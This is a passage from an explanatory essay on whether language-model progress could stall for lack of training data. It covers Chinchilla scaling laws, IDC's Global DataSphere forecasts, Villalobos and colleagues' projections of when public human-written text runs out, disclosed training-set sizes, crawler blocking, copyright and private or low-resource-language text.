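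The ratio itself depends on A and B. For the compute DeepMind spent on its earlier model Gopher, the refit gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues, using other methods, chose nearly the same values for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The usual rule is now 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that some of the original parameter counts were in doubt by as much as 15%, but that the rule still held after correcting them.

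Before Chinchilla, developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this recommendation partly to a training schedule that suited long runs and understated how well short ones could do, and partly to the small size of most of the models Kaplan's team trained. The correction matters for the stall argument because it greatly increased the demand for text. If compute grows fivefold a year, the square-root rule calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year, close to the 2.4 times by which datasets actually grew.

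Many developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't count the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for each token, so smaller models take less compute to run. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. According to the refit, a model with 186 billion parameters could have reached the same loss on 3.3 trillion tokens with about 40% less training compute, but running it would have taken 2.7 times as much compute. The smaller model uses less compute overall once users have put about 11 trillion tokens through it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) summarises research which found that scaling laws still predict well for models trained this long.

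So developers want so much text today partly because they want to save money on running models. A developer who ran short of text could go back to larger models and, if the refit holds at this scale, get the same loss with less than a quarter as much. The larger models would answer more slowly and cost more to run.

### A slowdown without a wall

The formula does not set an amount of data at which progress stops. Each tenfold increase in data removes between 48% and 57% of the remaining data term. Under the refit, the data term shrinks by about 27% a year if datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, but it would shrink by less than 2% a year if their growth dropped to 5% a year. Diminishing returns therefore slow progress gradually, and the gains from data would nearly stop only if growth in the data supply also failed.

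Researchers don't agree on why the loss follows a power law. A 2023 proposal by Eric Michaud and colleagues starts from the fact that some things in text are common and most are rare. If text contains many separate facts and skills, the k-th most common appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and a model learns each after seeing it a certain number of times, then a model given ten times as much text learns about 4.6 times as many. Because the newly learned items are rarer, they affect fewer predictions, and the loss due to items still unknown falls to about 46% of what it was. That is in line with both columns of the table. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from a pattern in which a few items are common and most are rare, in this case words, and derives a scaling law from how vocabulary grows with the length of a text.

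*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account, which could be tested on real text. In its theory, more data helps because it lets a model use words further back. The connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and a weak connection is hard to tell from chance in a small dataset. If the connection's strength falls as 1/n^c at a distance of n tokens, a model can detect connections in a dataset of D tokens up to a distance of roughly D^(1/(2c)), because chance variation shrinks with the square root of D. If the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as 1/n^g when the last n tokens are known, then the loss above the floor falls as 1/D^(g/(2c)).

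Both g and c are properties of the text, and Cagnetta and colleagues measured them on simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Without any adjustment, the predicted exponents matched the learning curves of small Transformers well. Different Transformer designs also gave consistent values of g, which would help explain why Hestness and colleagues found it so hard to make a curve steeper by improving the model. The theory covers cases where data is the only limit, and nobody has tested it on models close to frontier size. Other researchers have found power laws in artificial data that has no long tail. The exponent may not be fixed either, since a 2022 paper by Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that choosing training examples carefully can make error fall faster than a power law.

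### What a small fall in loss can buy

A fall of 0.02 in loss can reflect an important improvement, because loss is an average over many tokens, most of them easy to predict. The fall could mean that every correct token became 2% more likely. It could also mean that 99 predictions in 100 stayed the same, while in the other the probability of the correct token rose from 10% to 74%. If those rare tokens are the results of calculations or the decisive steps in proofs, the model has learned to do something it could not do before, whereas better recall of minor footballers' names would matter little to most users.

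Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time.

The formula doesn't predict which abilities arrive at which loss. OpenAI says GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. According to OpenAI, nobody could have known in advance what loss either ability would require. It expects further transformative abilities when its measured loss reaches about 0.7, but says it doesn't know what they will be. In a comment that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reprints, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also says that nobody predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart.

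Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, measured against the spread of human scores. The gap was 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test and 0.5 on the SAT, a university entrance exam. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered OpenAI's loss by only about 0.08. The post's guess, with "huge error bars", is that each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, improves results by a little over one standard deviation.

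### Whether scaling is worth its cost

A scaling law can keep holding after further scaling stops being worthwhile. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and calculates from Kaplan and colleagues' exponents that the data required grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the compute as the 20th. Halving the loss would therefore take a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord finds the yearly progress impressive, but poor relative to the compute used.

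These powers are so extreme partly because Ord counts the floor as part of the inaccuracy. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve the total loss of a large modern model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that, with the best split between parameters and tokens, the loss above the floor is a power law in compute. Under the refit, halving that part takes about 50 times the compute and 7 times the data, which is still a lot but far less than a million times.

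The main reason companies might pay anyway, which Ord himself gives, is that a model's value can rise much faster than its accuracy, particularly if it becomes able to replace a lot of human labour or improve AI itself. Each expensive step could then earn enough to pay for the next, until money, chips, power or data ran out. OpenAI did use less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many people in early 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. These are reasons to pause scaling for a while, and they don't imply that the scaling law had failed.

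Returns also diminish on the compute a model uses while answering. The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* argues that the average return per dollar is the wrong measure if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem and a $100 query cannot. The blogger was not sure whether such thresholds exist. They apparently do in mathematics, since OpenAI had already been giving its models open problems before the breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76.

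## How much data the world produces: the IDC forecasts

Under the scaling formula, the gains from data nearly stop only if the supply of data stops growing. The best-known figures on how fast the world's data grows come from the market-research firm IDC. Every year IDC publishes a five-year forecast of the Global DataSphere, its name for all the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume in a year. The totals are in zettabytes. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or a billion terabytes, and one byte can store one character of plain English text.

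### How IDC arrives at a total

*The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018) describes the method in a short appendix. IDC starts with more than 70 categories of device that create or capture data, including medical scanners, surveillance cameras, televisions, PCs, phones and petrol pumps. It estimates how many are in use in each region and industry, calculates how much data they create or capture and how much of it people copy and consume, and adds up the results.

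So the total is a model's estimate rather than a count. It depends on what IDC assumes about each kind of device, and the appendix doesn't list those assumptions. Checking them is also expensive, since IDC charges $7,500 for the nine pages that define its 2026 categories.

Most people come across these figures in free white papers paid for by companies that make hard drives. Seagate's *Leading Market Research Firm Concludes Enterprise to Become World’s Data Steward* (2018) announced the Seagate-sponsored white paper by Reinsel and colleagues. Seagate also sponsored IDC white papers in 2017 and 2025, and its competitor Western Digital sponsored one in September 2026. Both companies benefit if their customers expect a large increase in data, so neither has much reason to publicise a low total, though this doesn't make the totals wrong.

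### The forecasts from 2017 to 2026

Seagate (2017) publicised a forecast of 163 zettabytes for 2025. A year and a half later, Reinsel and colleagues estimated the total for 2018 at 33 zettabytes and raised the forecast for 2025 to 175. TechTarget's *Is your data infrastructure ready for the zettabyte era?* reports an IDC projection of 394 zettabytes for 2028, apparently from the forecast for 2024 to 2028.

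*Content Creation in the Age of Generative AI* (Wright, Burns and Ireland, 2025) gives the next forecast, 213.6 zettabytes for 2025 and 527.5 for 2029. The newest forecast, in Western Digital's *The Next AI Challenge*, is 274 zettabytes for 2026 and more than 718 for 2030.

| Period of forecast | First year | Last year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2025 | 33 ZB | 175 ZB | 27% |
| 2024 to 2028 | – | 394 ZB | – |
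| 2025 to 2029 | 213.6 ZB | 527.5 ZB | 25% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 274 ZB | 718 ZB | 27% |

*Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a set of slides from April 2026 by IDC's chief executive, Larini, presents the 2025 to 2029 forecast as a rate, rising from 6.9 petabytes (thousand terabytes) a second in 2025 to 17.1 in 2029. These rates come to about 218 and 539 zettabytes a year, both about 2% higher than the totals in the white paper. The difference disappears if IDC counted 1,024 petabytes to the exabyte, as computer engineers often do, rather than 1,000. Growth is about 25% a year either way.

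The later estimate for 2025, 213.6 zettabytes, is 22% higher than the 175 that IDC forecast in 2018. It implies that data grew about 31% a year, rather than the 27% IDC had expected. The comparison is only a weak test of the 2018 forecast, because the later figure also comes from a model. IDC has also raised its forecasts for later years. If growth is steady within each forecast, the newest one implies about 564 zettabytes for 2029, about 7% more than the previous one.

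IDC underestimated how much data the world would generate but overestimated how much storage it would have. In 2018 it expected businesses alone to have 13.6 zettabytes of storage installed by 2025, but Wright and colleagues put the whole world's capacity in 2025 at 11.2 zettabytes.

Articles that quote these totals sometimes mix forecasts from different years. TechTarget says IDC reported 181 zettabytes for 2025, which matches neither the 2018 forecast nor the estimate IDC published in October 2025. Growth from 181 zettabytes to TechTarget's figure of 394 for 2028 would be 30% a year, faster than in any forecast in the table.

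### Why most of it is no use for training

Photos and video would make up 144 of the 274 zettabytes in 2026, more than half of the total, IDC told the Associated Press, according to Digital Camera World's *What do they mean by "144 zettabytes of photo and video data* (2026). Playtech's *Omenirea va ajunge la 144 de zettabytes de fotografii și videoclipuri* (2026), a Romanian article on the same figure, notes that this includes streams, broadcasts and copies as well as the original recordings. Streaming a film to a million households therefore adds far more to the total than the original recording does, but a model could learn nothing from the second stream that it could not learn from the first.

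Machines that record their surroundings produce much of the rest. In 2018, IDC expected connected devices such as sensors, cameras and cars to create over 90 of the 175 zettabytes it forecast for 2025. It estimated that a self-driving car could create more than 3 terabytes an hour, mostly video from its cameras. It also expected consumers' share of the data to fall to 36% by 2025, with businesses and other organisations generating the rest. Much of what they generate, such as factory readings, bank records and medical scans, is private, so an AI developer would need permission to use it even if it were useful.

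Very little of the data is kept. Reinsel and colleagues mention data that devices discard, overwrite or hold for only milliseconds. Western Digital puts the world's installed storage at roughly 13 zettabytes in 2026, less than 5% of what IDC expects the world to generate that year. Much of that storage already holds older data.

Digital Camera World reports that 3 to 5% of the year's data is stored permanently. IDC's figures suggest that even this is too high. Storage capacity grew by only about 2 zettabytes between 2025 and 2026, which is less than 1% of the year's 274 zettabytes of data. Permanently keeping 3 to 5% would have required deleting a lot of older data, unless a lot of storage was empty. The range may instead be the ratio of total storage capacity to one year's data, which is 4.7% in 2026 and 3.6% in the forecast for 2030.

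Larini's slides put the share of original content at one in ten and call the rest "mostly regurgitation". They cite an IDC report, *Revelations in the Global DataSphere, 2025*, and the 2025 to 2029 forecast, but don't define "original" or explain how IDC measured it. They also advertise an IDC product meant to help customers filter out noise. A low share is still plausible, because the total includes copying and consumption by design.

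If the share is right, about 21 of the 214 zettabytes in 2025 were original, and those 21 would fill all the world's storage nearly twice. Original data isn't necessarily useful or varied. Ten hours of footage from a camera pointed at an empty car park would presumably count as original, because nobody had recorded it before.

### A year's data next to a training set

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest text datasets any developer has disclosed. An English word and the space after it take about six bytes, and a token is about 0.8 of a word, so a token takes about five bytes. The whole dataset is therefore about 180 terabytes, which would fit on nine 20-terabyte hard drives.

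That is less than a billionth of the 213.6 zettabytes that IDC estimates for 2025. On average, the world generated that many bytes every fortieth of a second that year. One of the self-driving cars IDC describes would need two and a half days to generate as many. Developers collect far more text than they keep, but even a raw collection a hundred times as large would equal less than three seconds of the world's output.

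The contrast mostly shows that bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. A writer at Digital Camera World jokes about deleting 947 of the 950 photographs he took of one tree, about 47 gigabytes. By the same conversion, that is slightly more data than OpenWebText, a 2019 web dataset of 9 billion tokens. A language model trained on OpenWebText learns grammar, many facts and some ability to answer questions, while the 947 photographs would teach an image model hardly anything it could not learn from the other three.

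Larini's slides also compare the data generated each second with more than 17 billion books, or about two for every person on Earth. At about a megabyte per book, a reasonable size for the text of a long one, this matches the rate forecast for 2029.

### What generative AI adds

IDC has predicted since 2023 that AI would increase the amount of data, but it has been cautious about how soon. In *The Potential Impact of Generative AI on the Global DataSphere* (2023), IDC said generative AI was likely to speed up data creation. The title of its 2024 to 2028 forecast includes the phrase "upsurge in data will take time". Adam Wright, who runs the forecasts, expected a lag while computer systems and people's trust in the technology caught up.

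IDC's *Generative AI's Impact on Data Generation and Storage* (2025) says that much of what generative AI tools produce is temporary or kept only selectively. Wright describes a shift towards "different data" as well as more data. In December, IDC (2025) said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would have an incremental effect in the near term and possibly a large one later. Four months later, Larini's slides predicted an "exponential increase" from a billion agents.

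AI-written text is a tiny part of these totals. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reports an estimate that AI systems now generate about 5 billion tokens a second, which matches the size of Qwen3's training set every two hours. At five bytes a token, a year of this output is about 0.8 exabytes, or 0.0003% of the data that IDC expects for 2026. Even the 317 billion tokens a second projected for 2030 would be less than 0.01% of that year's total. AI can therefore greatly increase the supply of text without noticeably changing the size of the DataSphere. Any large effect on the total has to come from images, video, copies and other kinds of data.

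For the white paper by Wright and colleagues, IDC surveyed 1,034 decision-makers at medium and large organisations that already used generative AI. About 78% said their organisation now made content that it had not made before, often because doing so had cost too much or taken too long. Two-thirds reported more files, and nearly three-quarters reported larger ones. These are adopters' impressions, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

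The same survey offers evidence that company archives are becoming more repetitive. About 57% of respondents said they made several versions of the same content more often than before, and 46% said their organisation was saving more similar or surplus files as a result. A quarter kept every version, and another quarter usually threw the extras away. However, 45% said their organisations already used version control and deduplication to manage AI output. The survey does not show that text on the public web has become more alike.

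Companies are also keeping more data. Western Digital's *The Economics of Data* summarises a later survey of 763 decision-makers in seven countries, in which 94.7% said their organisation had stored more data over the past year because of AI. More than 90% had bought or sold more datasets than in earlier years. Some private data is evidently coming up for sale, but the published results don't show how much of it is text or whether developers of large models are buying it.

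### What the totals mean for the stall argument

Language models need varied, readable text, and the DataSphere has no separate figure for that. Its total of hundreds of zettabytes a year makes any training set look negligible, but doesn't show that training data won't run out. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year and the world's data grew 25% a year, a training set would take about 32 years to match a single year's total in bytes. Text could run out long before then without any sign of it in IDC's figures.

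The figures are just as weak as evidence for a shortage. Data growing at 25% a year and training sets growing at 140% don't show that supply will fall behind, because text may grow faster or slower than video and sensor readings. Developers also draw on everything people have written and kept over many years, whereas IDC measures what appears in a single year. The claim that one item in ten is original doesn't show a shortage either, because it is a single figure with no trend and developers routinely remove exact copies before training.

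The forecasts give some support to the premise that the supply of data grows at a limited rate. IDC's measure is about as broad as a measure of data can be, and its forecasts are publicized largely by companies that benefit from high numbers, yet they show growth of only 25 to 27% a year. If the stock of usable text grew that fast, and training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, the ratio of the stock to the training set would shrink by a factor of about 1.9 each year. A stock 100 times as large as the current training set would then last about seven years.

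After that, training sets could grow only as fast as the stock. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss due to limited data would shrink by about 8% a year, compared with 27% before. The start of that slowdown depends on how much usable text exists, which researchers such as Villalobos and colleagues estimate directly in tokens.

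## When public human-written text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues project when public human-written text would run out, meaning the year when one training run would use all the usable text people have put on the public web. They compare the projected supply with the amount of text developers will want for a single model. Their median date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. These figures come from the 2024 version of their paper, which thoroughly revised the 2022 original and appears to be the latest.

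### Counting the text on the web

Google doesn't publish the size of its search index, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and compared the share of pages containing each word in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, with the number of results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in the collection and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface they used, so the method could easily be off by a factor of two.

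They take an average page to have 7,000 bytes of text and a token to be 4 bytes. That is slightly less than the 5 bytes of plain English prose, since computer code, for example, splits into shorter tokens. This gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 437 trillion tokens

The published estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. This is probably higher than the product of the central values because the calculation multiplied full ranges of possible values. The Common Crawl archive had about 75 billion distinct web addresses at the time, or about 130 trillion tokens by the same conversion.

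Much web text is useless for training, so Villalobos and colleagues assume that only 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens would survive filtering, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion. They then count the stock as 2 to 5 times larger, because developers can train on the same text several times and still gain from it. Taking the middle of each range, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 is about 325 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues round this to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the rest is repetition.

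They expect this stock to grow slowly. In their model, people add text in proportion to the number of internet users, which is world population times the share of people online. That share follows an S-curve and is already past the steep part. The number of posts on Reddit fits this pattern better than it fits steady exponential growth. A December 2024 feature in Nature puts the resulting growth in usable text at less than 10% a year, well below the 25% or more that IDC forecasts for all data.

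Even that may be too high, because Google's index has fluctuated around a stable size for about a decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also deliberately limit its index by dropping the least useful pages, or the index may miss growth outside the West. If the stock does grow 10% a year, the part of the loss due to limited data would shrink by only about 3% a year under the refitted Chinchilla formula once developers have used the whole stock.

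### When developers would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues combine two projections of demand. One simply extends the past growth of datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from how much compute developers will have and how much text the Chinchilla rule calls for. Putting 20 tokens per parameter, or N = D/20, into the usual compute formula, C = 6 × N × D, gives C = 6D²/20, or

D = √(20C/6)

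A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens (the square root of 20C/6, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁴) for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expect runs to reach this size in 2028, the same year they expect demand for text to equal the stock. A stock of exactly 300 trillion tokens would support a run of only 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, but at the rate compute has been growing, runs would go from that size to 5 × 10²⁸ in about five months.

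Developers who want models that are cheaper to run will need to train them on more text. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the same compute requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Training datasets grow by roughly that much in a year, so the text would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, developers would need ten times as much text, and it would run out in 2025.

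To see how far developers might go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a profit-maximising company whose customers buy more when its AI is better or cheaper. The more sensitive customers are to quality and price, the more profitable it is to train a small model for longer, and some plausible settings lead to the 100-fold case. Small models already go beyond that. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, one of which has 3.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, around 300 times the Chinchilla ratio. But a small model can have an extreme ratio without coming near the limits of the stock. No developer has disclosed a training set close to 300 trillion tokens, so the 2025 date has passed without any sign that it was right.

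The date depends only weakly on the size of the stock, because demand is growing fast. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text lasts only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase would add "around three years of scaling". The uncertainty about the stock, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, therefore shifts the date by less than three years. An error in the growth rate matters much more. If datasets grew 25% a year, the same range would shift the date by about ten years.

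### Why the date moved

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarised the first version of their forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, with a median date of 2024, and ordinary web text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

They defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, an editor's approval or votes from readers. They estimated how many words existed in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, as in the datasets of the time. The total came to about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens.

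Two findings in 2023 then raised the estimated stock of text. Carefully filtered web pages were found to train models better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments also showed that repeating text for a few epochs did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Meanwhile, the estimated growth of datasets rose from about 1.7-fold a year to 2.4-fold, which on its own would have brought the date closer. Over about a year and a half, the estimated stock of good text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, and the median date became four years later.

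Read literally, the first forecast was fairly accurate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the supposed stock of high-quality text. But passing that limit had little effect, because developers had found that other text was useful for training too, contrary to what the forecast had assumed. Its estimate of the stock of ordinary text was much less precise, ranging from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words depending on who was collecting it. Villalobos and colleagues thought that a single company such as Google could probably obtain 100 trillion words, and all the major technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and meetings, which they considered far outside what the public would accept.

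Villalobos and colleagues were much less alarmed than their projected dates suggest. When they polled members of their team in 2022, the average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The projected dates assume that trends continue without big gains in data efficiency, an assumption they described as unrealistic.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

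The most useful check on the 2024 forecast is the size of training sets since then. Some developers still publish token counts. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion tokens, also of mixed kinds, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, about one pass through a collection of more than 32 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *CypherTurn* (2026), a paper on querying databases, lists sizes for several other models, including DeepSeek's previous generation.

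| Model | Year | Training tokens | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | Text |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Text |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | Text |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 trillion | Text, images and video |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Text |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion | Text, images, audio and video |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | Text, much of it synthetic |

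If datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Qwen3's dataset matched the 2025 figure. The largest total disclosed for 2026 is about half the projected 86 trillion, and it includes data other than text.

One possible reason is that good text is getting harder to find. Developers may also have moved compute into post-training, or found that better filtering was a cheaper way to improve a model. The table leaves out the most capable models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, which could contain far more text than any in the table. DeepSeek's datasets were still growing about 1.7-fold a year between its third and fourth generations.

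Token counts are also only roughly comparable. Korean developers trained the model in *Motif 3* (2026) on 12.5 trillion tokens, but their method of splitting text can put several words in one token. Other developers' methods would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* uses a collection of 22 trillion tokens for its mid-sized models, but about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic, which means that far fewer than 22 trillion came from people.

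If the largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold a year from 45 trillion tokens in mid-2026, it would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in the autumn of 2028, almost exactly when Villalobos and colleagues predicted. If it instead kept growing 25% a year, as it did from Qwen3 to Inkling, it would reach 300 trillion in about 2035. Developers who want only distinct text have less room, because the estimate allows about 100 trillion tokens before repetition. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are already about a third of that, though the share could be anywhere from 16% to 63% given Villalobos and colleagues' range for filtering.

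Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as many as the largest training datasets. But much of that text is repeated. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues reported that about half of the web addresses in each monthly crawl had appeared in an earlier one.

### Text that developers may not be able to use

Websites are increasingly trying to keep AI developers out. According to Nature, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues examined the best and most heavily used websites behind three common training datasets. In 2023, less than 3% of the tokens came from sites that restricted crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A year later the share was 20% to 33%. Longpre said at the end of 2024 that he strongly suspected developers were already feeling the shortage.

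Losing a third of all text would bring the 2028 date forward by less than six months, for the same reason that a larger stock would delay it only slightly. Longpre's figures are more worrying for quality than for quantity, because good sites are more likely to block crawlers. The blocks also put newcomers at a disadvantage. A developer who copied a newspaper's archive in 2022 still has it, while a new company or a university may have to pay for it. Many of the blocks are only requests, which a crawler's owner can ignore if they are willing to take the legal risk.

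That legal risk is still uncertain. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight other American newspapers followed in April 2024. OpenAI says its training is lawful because the law should allow an AI to learn from public text as a person does. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, largely accepted that argument for books Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it kept in a library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

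At 125,000 tokens a book, the books covered by the payment contain about 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of DeepSeek's latest dataset. The payment was three times what the largest training runs were costing in compute. It settled a claim about piracy, so it isn't a market price, and nobody would pay as much for an ordinary web page. Still, a general duty to pay for text could limit training sets long before the text ran out. Some developers already pay voluntarily. OpenAI told Nature that it uses partnerships to obtain data that isn't public.

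Private text is the other large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on social networks by multiplying the number of users by how often they post and how long the posts are. This gave about 100 trillion tokens for Facebook alone. They then divided each network's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. These estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with an average of 760 trillion, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of ten.

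For messages, they started from the 100 billion a day that people sent through Facebook's apps in 2020, at an average of 5.7 words each. They count this as 165 trillion tokens a year, but they seem to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token when they should have divided, which gives about 260 trillion. They estimate around 3,000 trillion tokens of public and private text together, and adding all the private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

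Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of the text in private messages and social media posts. Training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy and could lead a model to reveal what someone wrote. Most posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and the text is split among competing companies. A company can still train on the text it already has, as Meta does to some extent. Stanford CRFM reports that Llama 4's training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Zoom's terms rule out training AI on customers' calls, while the transcription service Otter trains on recordings after removing identifying details.

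### Languages with little text

The amount of public text varies widely between languages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English and only about 5% are in Chinese, although China has more internet users than any other country. If the same share holds for the whole indexed web, it contains about 26 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which 2.6 to 10 trillion would remain after filtering. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more tokens than that in 2024, counting all languages, so a developer who wanted to train a similar model only on Chinese text would have run out by then.

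This estimate is probably low. Chinese people write a great deal inside apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues also cite an observatory of online languages that puts English at only 20% of web content. If so, there is about 3.3 times as much text in other languages as Common Crawl suggests. Applying that factor to Chinese gives between 8 and 33 trillion usable tokens, at most about the size of one current training set.

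Chinese developers have avoided the problem by training on many languages at once, along with mathematics and code. A model can learn algebra from English textbooks and use it to answer questions in Chinese. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, before post-training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.1% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 90.1% on MMLU, its English counterpart. The exams aren't equally hard, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a serious weakness in Chinese. Some facts are written down in only one language, and a model has to learn those from text in that language. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual collection for this model partly to capture them.

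The limit is severe for smaller languages. For *Arkios* (2026), a bilingual English and Nepali model, the developers gathered all the public Nepali text they could practically obtain and ended up with 4.18 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would match that to a model of about 200 million parameters. Theirs has about a billion, so they trained it mostly on English and repeated the Nepali text many times. They expect a larger model to improve mainly in English. Nepali already has the shortage that Villalobos and colleagues predict for the whole web. This shortage limits how well a model handles Nepali, but not what AI can do in general.

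### After the stock is used up

Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop when a training run first uses the whole stock. One option is to train a larger model on the same text. At 300 trillion tokens and the matching model size, the refitted Chinchilla formula puts the loss only about 0.022 above its floor. An infinitely large model would remove roughly half of that gap, and the rest is due to the limited data.

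Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training larger models on a fixed amount of data could improve them at most as much as using about 100 times more compute would if text and parameters grew together. Achieving that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, because growing only the model is inefficient, and the resulting models would be expensive to run. They think this approach could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years before it levelled off.

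They write that developers will need something new to keep going beyond about 2030, most importantly synthetic data, learning from images, video and other kinds of data, or methods that learn more from each token. They expect these efforts to succeed, mainly because developers have so far spent far less on data than on compute and would spend more on data if it became the limit. They also point to the steady improvement in algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated. Part of that improvement comes from using data better, and that part might be enough to make up for the missing text, though they don't know how large it is.

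They were less hopeful about choosing training text more carefully, since the experiments they knew of had found modest gains. One found that it helped less than tripling the dataset did. Their view now looks too pessimistic, given how much compute Patel and Han later saved with better datasets. But stricter selection also reduces the amount of text that counts as usable, so the text can run out sooner, even though running out would matter less.

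The 2024 paper concludes that developers can't keep relying on public human text for another decade, but will probably adopt other sources before it runs out. Villalobos told Nature, "I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies." Some developers have since begun to switch early. The team behind K2-Horizon made trillions of tokens of synthetic data for models that needed only 15 to 22 trillion tokens in total, even though the public web still held several times that total in usable human text.

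## Why similar data teaches a model less

The way models are trained gives a good reason to accept the fourth premise of the stall argument, that similar data teaches a model less. The training signal from a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token predicted at 99% gives a signal 90 times weaker than one predicted at 10%. Another copy of a news report that the model already predicts almost perfectly therefore changes the model very little.

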